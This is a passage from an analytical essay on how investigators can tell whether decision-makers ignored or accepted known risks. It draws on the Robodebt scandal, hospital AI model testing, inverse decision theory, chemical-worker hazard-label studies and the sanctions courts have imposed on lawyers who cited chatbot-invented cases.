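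Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaged over the whole year, her income was $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The law required officials to assess what she had actually earned in each fortnight.

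The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. Human Services described the idea to Social Services in October 2014. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one Social Services official who attended the meetings found the idea laughable and another found it so bad that he wanted to swear, but neither said so to Human Services.

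In November, a policy official at Social Services advised his colleagues that averaging didn't accord with the law and that he couldn't see how anyone could defend the debts in court. In December, a departmental lawyer wrote more cautiously that such debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". A colleague had noted that they needed to "close the loop" with Human Services, but the Christmas break began and nobody followed up. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the later Royal Commission into the scheme found no evidence that the November advice reached Human Services at the time.

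The events so far mostly show filtering, caused by politeness, delays by lawyers and a holiday. But Human Services had not tried very hard to find out whether the scheme was legal. In December its staff stated in a checklist for the proposal that somebody had assessed the legal risk and that the scheme needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that they had consulted any of the department's lawyers.

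The warning did reach the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, in February 2015, when Human Services sent him a brief stating that Social Services thought the law would have to change. Morrison let the two departments develop the proposal further. A week later Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, told Social Services staff that the revised scheme wouldn't use averaging. He also removed references to averaging from the proposal and added a statement that the way officials assessed income wouldn't change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had deliberately misled Social Services and classed this as serious corrupt conduct. In March, a cabinet committee approved a document that didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

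The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why the need for new legislation had disappeared, and raised the possibility that he had dishonestly refrained from asking. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he hadn't noticed the inconsistency, since the proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio and ministers relied on senior officials to check such things. The anti-corruption commission also thought that asking wouldn't have helped. By then, the Social Services officials who had first objected had come to believe that Human Services had long used averaging as a last resort, so they would probably have told him there was no problem.

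### Not scaring the horses

Avoidance is easier to see after the scheme came under public attack. In January 2017, while the Ombudsman was beginning an investigation, lawyers at Human Services drafted a note on averaging that recommended getting an opinion from the Australian Government Solicitor, where they had found a lawyer with time to write it. A later draft omitted the recommendation, and the request went no further. The Royal Commission concluded that the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, had stopped it. But the lawyers told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that nobody had ordered them to stop. One explained that they couldn't seek outside advice unless the part of the department running the scheme asked for it.

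On 21 January Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, emailed the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, that she wanted "to be ready with something but not scare the horses" and wasn't sure they needed outside advice yet. Musolino replied that nobody had advised on the whole process. Two days later Musolino recommended a full legal review if the department wanted assurance, and listed questions for it, including whether averaging was lawful when officials had no other information about someone's income. Golightly decided against the review.

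Musolino later said she would have pushed harder for the advice if she had believed there was a real problem, but at that stage she didn't know whether there was one. She would have needed the advice to find out. She also said she wouldn't have been brave enough to confront Golightly directly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Musolino and Campbell of corrupt conduct and attributed the decision to Golightly. Golightly had died before the inquiries began, so she couldn't give her own account, and some of the evidence against her comes from colleagues who were under investigation themselves.

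Other people kept the answer from coming out. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. Human Services had contracted PwC to write a report, but the consultants never delivered a final version, and the Commission thought it more likely than not that Golightly had told them they didn't need to. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how Social Services lawyers sought advice in September to justify averaging. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government then cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid the money.

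Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that it was remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality". In a 2021 ruling on the affair, federal judge Bernard Murphy had been more reluctant to infer bad faith. He said that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

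Each of Kagan and Scholz's pictures fits someone involved in the scheme. Withnell deliberately deceived his colleagues. Some of the scheme's designers honestly believed that averaging needed no new law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission described their branch as profoundly ignorant of social security law, and listed this ignorance, a rushed timetable and pressure from Golightly among the causes of Withnell's deceit. Whether "the government knew" in 2015 has no single answer, because the officials who understood the problem best weren't the ones who approved the scheme.

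### Hospitals that don't test their models

A model that predicts which patients are likely to become seriously ill may work in one hospital but fail in another with different patients or record-keeping. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

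In a 2021 study at the University of Michigan's hospital, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. A hospital that relied on the developer's much better figures would have lacked information that it could have found in its own records.

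Developers with good intentions can also miss problems. Kroll and colleagues discuss a model that helped decide which patients should get extra care. Its developers had worried about bias but didn't notice that the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill she was, and less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions.

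The survey didn't cover why hospitals hadn't tested their models. Nong and colleagues found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had built their own models, so a lack of money and expertise probably explains much of the gap. It is harder to explain why fewer hospitals test for bias than for accuracy, because a hospital that has tested for accuracy already has most of the data and staff it needs to test for bias. It may still have too few patients from small groups to get a reliable answer, or it may prefer not to have a document showing that it treats some patients worse. A federal summary of the 2024 survey reported higher figures, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, though some of the increase may come from how it counted hospitals that test only some of their models.

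### Telling filtering from avoidance

People can't avoid the answer to a question they don't know exists, so investigators can start by identifying who was in a position to ask. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court used a similar test for wilful blindness, which requires a person to believe that a fact is probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In early 2015, Morrison could have asked about the law, but he would probably have got a reassuring answer from people who believed it. Golightly could have got an independent opinion in 2017 by approving her own chief counsel's recommendation.

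How much a decision-maker would lose by asking also matters. Suppose One and Two each think there is a 90% chance that their system is completely safe and a 10% chance that it is unsafe, with a 20% risk of harm. The overall risk is then 2%. As before, success brings a gain of 10, and harm would mean a loss of 90 for One and 10 for Two. A test would show for certain whether the system is unsafe.

| | Deploys without testing | Tests, then decides freely | Tests, and must stop if the system is unsafe |
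|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Two | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9 |

One would pay up to 1 for the test because it would prevent a deployment that One would regret. The test is worth nothing to Two, who would deploy an unsafe system anyway. If a bad result would force Two to stop, perhaps because a regulator would see it, Two would pay up to 0.6 to avoid testing. So a decision-maker who turns down a cheap and informative test looks more like Two, although One would also turn it down if already certain that the system was safe. When the test is expensive, as it may be for a small hospital, turning it down is much weaker evidence that the decision-maker is like Two.

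People who stop asking once the answers become unfavourable may also be avoiding information. NASA's engineers kept examining the O-rings after every flight, which counts against avoidance, at least on their part. At Human Services, lawyers drafted a request for outside advice and then dropped it, and Golightly turned down the next recommendation while the press was attacking the scheme's legality. Asking until someone gives the desired answer has a similar effect, for the same reason as the unilateralist's curse. If five independent advisers each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unlawful scheme, the chance that at least one will approve it is about 67%.

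An organisation's errors can also suggest that it is avoiding information if they mostly benefit it, since honest carelessness should sometimes hurt it too. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations can use secrecy about their algorithms to hide choices that serve themselves at the public's expense. If one type of error is much more common than another, or errors fall mostly on one group, they would presume that the organisation should disclose more and let it argue otherwise. In Human Services' own analysis from 2014, averaging made debts about 13% larger, which favoured the government. That doesn't prove avoidance, because an honest mistake can also favour whoever makes it, but organisations scrutinise mistakes less when they benefit from them.

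The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would make it harder to filter or avoid information. Officials would have to attach any legal advice about the need for new legislation to the budget proposal itself, and the two departments would have to share legal advice when their work overlaps. A department could still decide not to have draft advice finalised, but it would have to record that decision and its reasons within three months.

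## How tests can tell ignorance from acceptance

Two decision-makers could deploy the same system for different reasons, one because she believes the risk is 2% and the other because he would tolerate any risk below 50%. An investigator who sees only the launches can't tell which of them was ignorant of the risk. Economists call this an identification problem. A launch is consistent with any believed risk below the decision-maker's threshold for deployment, such as a believed risk of 2% with a threshold of 10%, 20% with 50%, or 49% with 50%.

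To tell One and Two apart, the investigator has to change something and see how they react. Suppose she convinces both of them of the same new figure.

| Risk that both now believe | One (threshold 10%) | Two (threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Deploys | Deploys |
| 30% | Holds back | Deploys |
| 60% | Holds back | Holds back |

We can distinguish them only with a figure between the two thresholds. Even Two stops at 60%, so a warning of high enough risk stops people who accept a lot of risk as well as people who had underestimated it.

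But the investigator may fail to convince them. Suppose One gives the 30% warning a quarter of the weight and the old 2% estimate the rest. One's new estimate is 9%, still below 10%, so One deploys. Anyone who assumes that One believed the warning will conclude that One tolerates a 30% risk, as Two does. Deploying despite a warning therefore doesn't by itself prove that someone has accepted the risk.

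### Watching behaviour for longer

An investigator cannot work out what One and Two each want just by watching them, however long, without making further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to learn what people want by observing what they do.

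Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation, every possible reward function would fit her behaviour, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces the same actions.

An executive who deploys a dangerous system might want everyone to survive but underestimate the risk. She might want money and judge the risk correctly. She might even want to be poor, but reason so badly that she always does the opposite of what would make her poor.

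The paper's main result is that simplicity doesn't rule out the last explanation, though most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for a sensible explanation needs only a few more characters to reverse both the person's wants and her reasoning. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that she wants nothing and just happens to act as she does.

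They also argue that a realistic explanation must be long because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, a full account of people's reasoning would have to include that an irrelevant number can affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The proofs also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no settled definition.

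People infer each other's wants every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Revealed preference relies on a strong assumption of this kind, that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it an acceptable approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. A critic who infers that a chief executive prefers money to safety has assumed that she reasons well about safety.

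The investigator's test of One and Two also assumes that people generally act on what they believe. If she asks them what they believe, she has to assume as well that they mostly tell the truth, because answering is a form of behaviour. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming perfect rationality, though an executive facing a lawsuit could easily lie.

### Inferring a threshold from many decisions

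With stronger assumptions, choices can reveal a great deal. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses inverse decision theory. Its main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. The observer sees the same records and test results as the doctor and knows how likely a heart attack is given that evidence.

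Suppose a doctor assigns a harm of *c* to treating someone who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − *c* to failing to treat someone who is. If she minimises expected harm, she treats a patient when the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. If she treats patients at 11% but not at 9%, *c* is about 10%, so she considers a missed heart attack about nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

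The same calculation works for AI if holding a system back replaces treating a patient. Holding back a safe system gives up the gain *B*, and deploying a harmful one causes the loss *L*. When *B* and *L* are scaled to add up to 1, the scaled gain is *c* = *B*/(*B* + *L*), which is the deployment threshold.

Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions the observer needs to see. To estimate the threshold to within *ε*, with at most a probability *δ* of missing it by more, it is enough to observe

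$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how many of the cases fall close to the threshold. If the risks range evenly from 0 to 100%, 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740. An emergency doctor might see that many patients in a few months, but an AI company makes far fewer major launch decisions.

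The cases also have to be uncertain. Any official would release a traveller who tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test, so that decision doesn't show how the official weighs public health against freedom. Releasing a traveller who has some symptoms and no test result shows much more. Similarly, a thousand launches of obviously harmless chatbots don't show how a company would treat a 20% risk of disaster.

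The method still works for some kinds of imperfect reasoning. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, she can still find the doctor's threshold from about as many decisions as before. If she doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignores, she may still be able to find the threshold, but she needs further technical assumptions and many more decisions.

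However, the doctor must draw the right conclusions from whatever evidence she does use. Suppose that One reads every safety report but always believes that the risk is a fifth of its true value. One's estimate reaches 10% only when the true risk is 50%, so One and Two make the same choice at every level of risk, and the observer can't tell them apart by watching more launches. If One believes the risk is a tenth of its true value, as in the original example, One deploys at any risk short of certainty. An observer using inverse decision theory would conclude that One doesn't care about the harm at all.

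Inverse decision theory can measure how much risk people accept only if someone has first established that they estimate that risk correctly. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that observers rarely know the true probabilities, and that people may not maximise expected utility.

### Did belief move, and did behaviour change?

An investigator can avoid some of these problems by measuring belief separately from behaviour, before and after a warning. There are four possible results.

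| | Behaviour changed | Behaviour did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief moved** | The decision-maker probably lacked information | The decision-maker may accept the risk, may still think it is below the threshold, or may be unable to stop |
| **Belief did not move** | The warning probably changed the decision-maker's stakes | The decision-maker already knew, didn't believe the warning or didn't notice it |

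When a warning changes both a decision-maker's belief and their behaviour, an information deficit is the natural explanation, but it can be wrong. Decision-makers One and Two both change in this way, One after believing a warning of 30% risk and Two after believing a warning of 60%. Yet Two had no information deficit before the warning if the evidence at the time supported their original estimate of 20%. The investigator therefore has to compare the decision-maker's original belief with the evidence available then.

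If the decision-maker believes the warning and carries on, acceptance becomes a more likely explanation. Accepting a risk is sometimes sensible. Viscusi, in *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market*, describes a study in which people would pay 17 cents a bottle to avoid having to wear rubber gloves while using drain opener. He calculates that wearing the gloves is worthwhile only for someone who would put the cost of a hand burn at $5,000 or more. Anyone who puts it lower can believe the warning and reasonably ignore it.

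Smoking is a harder case. In a survey described in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (Viscusi, 1996), current smokers put the chance of dying from smoking at 47% on average, while scientific estimates for 1991 were between 18% and 36%. Underestimating that risk therefore can't explain why the average smoker in the survey smoked, although governments often assumed that people smoked because they didn't know how dangerous it was. Smokers may not all have accepted the risk either, because many people who want to give up nicotine can't. Similarly, a manager who wants to delay a launch may be unable to if her board overrules her or a rival would launch anyway.

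Behaviour can also change without a change in belief. Suppose an engineer emails Two to say that the risk is 20%, which Two already believes. The email could come up in court or in a newspaper. If Two now expects to lose more than 40 in a disaster, instead of 10, Two holds the system back without having learned anything about its safety. A campaigner might wrongly conclude that Two had been ignorant and spend the next year sending private briefings to people like Two, which would not change their decisions.

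If a warning changes neither belief nor behaviour, the explanation again depends on the original belief. Someone who already believed the correct figure may have accepted the risk, but someone who said 2% both before and after a warning of 20% either didn't believe the warning or didn't take it in. After two years, a US government campaign had raised drivers' seat belt use only from 11.3% to 13.9%, against a target of 25%. According to Viscusi, campaigns like this fail because they tell people what they already know. He also suggests that people who knew they should wear a seat belt may not have realised how much it would reduce their risk. An investigator who asked them only whether seat belts make people safer would have missed this.

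### Chemical workers and new hazard labels

Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, measured both belief and choice among workers at four chemical plants. Viscusi describes the design in his 1996 article. The workers first rated how dangerous their jobs were on a scale that the researchers converted into a yearly probability of injury. The researchers then showed each worker a hazard label for one of four chemicals and said that this chemical would replace the ones they currently worked with. The workers rated the danger again and said how much more pay they would need and whether they would stay.

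The four chemicals were sodium bicarbonate (baking soda), which is practically harmless; chloroacetophenone, which irritates the eyes; asbestos, which causes cancer; and TNT, which is explosive. The table gives the average answers, with pay in 1982 dollars.

| Chemical on the label | Workers | Perceived yearly risk before | Perceived yearly risk after | Extra yearly pay demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
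| Sodium bicarbonate | 31 | 12% | 6% | $0 |
| Chloroacetophenone | 106 | 10% | 18% | $1,919 |
| Asbestos | 102 | 9% | 26% | $2,996 |
| TNT | 96 | 10% | 31% | $5,158 |

The baking soda group also saw a new label and answered the same questions twice, but its members lowered their estimate of the risk and wanted no extra pay. The other groups were therefore responding to the information on their labels, not just to seeing a new label.

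Workers who saw the more alarming labels also wanted more money. Dividing the extra pay by the increase in perceived risk gives about $240 per percentage point for chloroacetophenone, $180 for asbestos and $250 for TNT. These figures are fairly close, so the workers seem to have weighed their new beliefs against pay in a consistent way. Viscusi notes that the figures are also comparable to what American workers receive for risky jobs.

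In the TNT group, 73% of workers said they would quit if they got no extra pay. The other 27% might have disbelieved the label, or believed it and been willing to stay. Comparing each worker's answer with her estimate of the risk could distinguish those who disbelieved the label from those who accepted the risk, but counting resignations couldn't. Many workers also said they wouldn't take the same job again under the new conditions. On average, the labels changed both what workers believed and what they said they would do.

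The main weakness is that nobody had to quit or handle TNT. People often say they will leave a job and then stay, and a worker who hopes for a raise has a reason to ask for a lot. Some evidence suggests that workers do leave. The summary of the 1984 paper describes workers who take dangerous jobs without fully understanding them, learn about the risk at work, and quit if the pay doesn't make up for it. Viscusi attributes about a third of resignations in manufacturing to this.

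The study is still much more informative about ignorance and acceptance than research that looks only at wages. According to the Economic Policy Institute, economists usually compare wages across jobs with different average rates of fatal accidents and treat the difference in pay as the price at which workers accept the risk. But workers' beliefs about the risk don't necessarily match the accident rate, so someone who earns little extra for a dangerous job may be brave or may not know the job is dangerous.

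For example, Viscusi reports that non-smokers who wear seat belts receive about $83,200 in extra wages for each expected injury, while smokers who don't wear them receive about $26,100. He thinks the second group minds danger less. That is plausible, since they take more risks elsewhere in their lives, but they may also underestimate risks more often. The wage figures fit both explanations, just as the launch of a hazardous AI system fits both missing information and accepted risk.

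### Getting honest beliefs and real choices

An executive asked about her own product has a stronger reason to lie than a chemical worker does. Researchers can make honesty pay by using a scoring rule. They offer her a fixed sum and subtract a penalty that depends on her forecast *r* and on what happens. The penalty is $(1-r)^2$ if the harm occurs and $r^2$ if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is *p*, she expects a penalty of

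$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$$

which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Two, who believes 20%, expects a penalty of 0.16 after answering honestly and about 0.19 after claiming to believe 2%. If a penalty of 1 costs $1,000, the lie costs Two about $32.

An executive with millions of dollars in shares would pay $32 to look calm, so the answers would have to be anonymous as well. Scoring rules also need an event whose outcome researchers can check soon. They could never reward a correct prediction of human extinction, but they could ask whether outside testers will get a particular model to reveal customers' data within three months.

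People who read warnings may already be more cautious than people who don't, so researchers running information-provision experiments choose at random who receives the facts. Any later difference between the groups is then probably an effect of the facts. Researchers still have to check how people interpreted them. In a study that Viscusi describes, 99 adults compared several warnings, including one based on the wording proposed for California's Proposition 65, which requires labels on products containing certain dangerous chemicals. More than half thought that a standard warning about the sweetener saccharin indicated a smaller risk than the California warning did, although saccharin's estimated risk was about 40 times the level at which the California warning applied.

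A warning may also change the threshold itself. In another of Viscusi's examples, shoppers would pay about a dollar more for a bottle of insecticide if it caused 10 rather than 15 poisonings of each of two kinds per 10,000 bottles. But when the risk of each rose by 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy the product at any price. If AI decision-makers react to new risks in this way, they might hold back a system because of a danger they would have tolerated had they always known about it. Researchers who saw only the change in belief and the change in behaviour would overestimate how much the missing information had mattered.

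Researchers can test for acceptance more directly by changing who bears the loss. One and Two respond to opposite treatments.

| | Learns that the risk is 20% | Has to bear the full loss of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One | Holds back | Still deploys |
| Two | Still deploys | Holds back |

This works only if the penalty is moderate. If One expected to lose more than 490, One's threshold would fall below 2%, and One would hold back while still believing that the system was almost certainly safe. A ruinous penalty would stop both of them, so the regulator would not learn why they had deployed.

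Companies' existing decisions may contain similar evidence. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating a doctor's threshold separately for patients with and without insurance, to see whether she treats them equally. An investigator could likewise estimate a company's thresholds for harms to itself and harms to the public. Suppose a company won't launch a system that has a 5% chance of leaking its own trade secrets, but launches one that has a 30% chance of leaking equally valuable information about its customers. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the difference unless the company understands the risk to its customers much less well than the risk to itself.

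Researchers can also learn from whether a decision-maker wants more information, as in the earlier example of a free safety test. They could offer two versions of the same test, one whose result only the decision-maker sees and one whose result also goes to a regulator. Someone who takes only the private version is willing to learn the result but may be afraid of having to act on it. Someone who refuses both may be avoiding the truth or may be sure she already knows it.

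Internal documents are useful because people wrote them at the time, about real decisions. A memo can show that a director received a warning, and her reply may show whether she took it seriously. But staff who expect a lawsuit choose their words carefully or telephone instead, and documents can be misleading, as the Robodebt checklist about legal risk was. Investigators also tend to obtain such documents only after something has gone badly wrong, so it is hard to know how often people read similar warnings and decided not to go ahead.

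### What a study of AI decision-makers would need

No published study appears to have measured both what people with the authority to deploy an AI system believe about its risks and how a warning affects their decision. Field's survey experiment measured AI researchers' opinions but not deployment decisions, and the forecasters who argued about extinction for eight weeks weren't deciding whether to deploy a system. The race experiment measured players' actual choices, but in a game.

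An equivalent of the chemical workers' study could start with organisations that buy AI systems, because there are many of them. If 80% of hospitals would normally go ahead with a purchase, researchers would need about 80 hospitals in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 60%. The participants would have to be the people who approve purchases. Researchers would ask them how likely the system was to cause a specific harm within the next year, such as missing more than half of the patients with sepsis, and would score their answers later.

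One group would then get accurate test results it hadn't seen, and another would get harmless information, as the baking soda group did. A third group could get the same test results, with a copy sent to the hospital's insurer. If only this group held back, the stakes would be a better explanation than the information. A fourth group could get a guarantee that the developer would pay for any harm to patients. If these hospitals were more willing to buy the system but still believed the risk was the same, concern about their own losses had been holding them back. Researchers could also ask each hospital how large a discount it would want, the equivalent of the workers' extra pay.

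The results would be most informative if the systems' risks fell near the hospitals' thresholds for accepting risk. Researchers don't know those thresholds in advance, so they would probably have to use several systems with different known risks. They would also have to record actual purchases, since a manager who says she would cancel a contract may not do it.

Withholding a warning about a dangerous system from the comparison group is ethically problematic. Researchers could reduce the problem by studying less serious faults, or by recording the first decisions and then warning everyone before any system reached patients. But either change would make the decisions studied less like those about catastrophic risk. A hospital's response to a faulty sepsis alarm may be a poor guide to what an AI developer would do if it found signs in its own tests that a model could escape human control.

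Only a few people decide whether to release the most capable models, so researchers can't divide them into large groups. Researchers could instead ask each decision-maker, before testing begins, to write down which result would make them hold a model back and how likely they think that result is. If the tests produce that result and a company releases the model anyway, its leaders couldn't easily claim they had never considered the result serious. They might say they no longer trusted the test, but an investigator could then ask whether they had raised doubts about it before they saw the result.

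## When warnings change what professionals, users and officials do

Researchers can't run large experiments on the few people who release the most capable AI models, but they have warned thousands of other people about other risks and recorded what those people did. Judges have also warned lawyers for three years not to trust chatbots, with mixed results. Most of the people warned had much less to gain by ignoring the warnings than the head of an AI company would.

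### From worry to action

In *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014), the psychologists Sheeran, Harris and Epton combined the results of many experiments, including only those in which one group became significantly more concerned about a risk than a comparison group. In terms of the earlier two-by-two table, belief had already changed, and they tested whether behaviour changed too.

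When attempts to worry people succeeded, they strengthened intentions to act by 0.31 standard deviations and changed behaviour by only 0.23. If half of the comparison group acted, an effect of 0.23 means that roughly 59% of the more worried group did, or about nine more people in every hundred. Because intentions changed more than behaviour, a study that measures only intentions will probably overstate how well a warning works.

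The effect on behaviour rose to 0.45, or about 67% acting instead of 50%, when people also became more confident that the recommended action would work and that they could take it. Heightened concern also had more effect when the action was less burdensome. This may help explain why an AI developer might believe a warning and still deploy. If it expects a rival to go ahead anyway, it has little reason to think that holding back would work. This explanation is conjecture, because Sheeran and colleagues studied individuals rather than competing companies.

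Warnings don't always worry people. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* combined studies of messages about vaccination. The messages raised people's perception of the risk by only 0.16 standard deviations and had no statistically significant effect on whether they intended to get vaccinated.

### Doctors and mayors

In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told antidepressant makers to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, that the drugs could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In the trials behind the warning, about 4% of young patients taking the drugs had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. Christine Lu and colleagues later estimated in the *BMJ* that adolescents' use of antidepressants was 31% lower in the second year after the warnings than earlier trends predicted.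 Use also fell by about 15% among older adults, whom the warnings didn't cover.

The warning may have done harm. Lu and colleagues found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22% among adolescents over the same period, perhaps because more of them had untreated depression. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. The warning was not assigned at random, so its effects are also hard to separate from those of the heavy news coverage.

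Other FDA warnings had very different effects. In 2012, Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found that warnings about a specific drug often led to large falls in its use. When the FDA advised doctors to keep prescribing a drug but monitor patients more closely, doctors tended to prescribe it less and to increase monitoring only modestly and briefly. Switching drugs may have been easier than arranging more tests.

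A hospital choosing between two AI tools is like a doctor choosing between two drugs. The developer of a dangerous model is more like the drug's manufacturer, which loses the sale if the doctor switches.

Politicians can respond to information as well. Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, officials were willing to pay for the results of policy research and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters encourage people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

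These mayors had the authority to act, and the outcome was a real policy, so the result is much better evidence about decision-makers than a survey of their intentions. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, so a mayor gives up almost nothing by adopting them. Cancelling a popular AI system is harder because the mayor may have to admit a mistake and find a replacement.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

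In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 in Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury case against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for legal research. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such rulings, records that their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

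In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's database, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he was naive to suspect that newspaper coverage of the case around the world would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

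Courts have responded with more rules and heavier penalties. Philadelphia's federal court tells lawyers to disclose their use of AI and certify that they have checked every citation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge in Mississippi punished lawyers on both sides of a case, with penalties that included fines and two-year bans from appearing in her court.

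The number of recorded cases has kept growing. Charlotin's database listed 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill AI, a legal data company. American entries involving lawyers, rather than people representing themselves, rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how often those filings contain an invented citation that nobody checks, and how often someone notices and a judge mentions it in a decision that Charlotin can find, so a rise in cases doesn't by itself show that the warnings failed. If AI use grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, and a fake citation became three times as likely to end up in the database, the number of entries would rise fifteenfold, from 14 to 210, even if lawyers were as careless as before. If AI use grew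 tenfold instead, the same total would mean lawyers had become twice as careful.

The database also misses many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fake citations probably go unnoticed, that judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and that most state trial court decisions never reach the usual legal databases. Nobody knows whether the share of missing cases is growing or shrinking.

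A levelling off would be just as hard to interpret. In May 2026 Charlotin told Scientific American (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*) that the number had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Lawyers might have become more careful, or judges might have grown tired of writing about the problem. The database then grew by about 450 entries a quarter between May and October, though some of these may have been older decisions Charlotin had only just found.

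### Lawyers who do it again

Lawyers who repeat the mistake after a judge has punished them for it know that chatbots invent cases, so they are more informative than first offenders, who may never have heard of the problem.

A judge fined Raja Rajan, a lawyer with nearly 40 years' experience, $2,500 for errors in briefs he had written with AI, and sent him to legal education classes. About a year later, Rajan filed another brief containing an invented case and five other faulty citations, and the same judge fined him $5,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he was short of time and had asked a second chatbot to check the first one's citations. He admitted taking a shortcut and predicted that such penalties wouldn't deter everyone.

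In the Flycatcher trademark case, described in The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. His response to the court's questions contained another false citation. The judge warned him that using new technology didn't excuse him from checking, but he then filed another brief with an invented case. She found that he either knew his citations were unsound or consciously avoided finding out. His client lost the case by default, and she later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 of the other side's costs.

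These lawyers seem to have accepted the risk or avoided finding out about it. Suppose checking a brief would take a lawyer two hours, worth $600, and she would lose $3,000 if a judge caught a fake citation. Not checking saves her money on average if she thinks the chance of that is below 20%. The $3,000 is the median amount in Vaquill AI's analysis of American entries involving lawyers, but only 158 of the 587 entries record any payment above $1. If she stood to lose $100,000, perhaps because of a long ban, not checking would save her money only if she thought the chance was below 0.6%.

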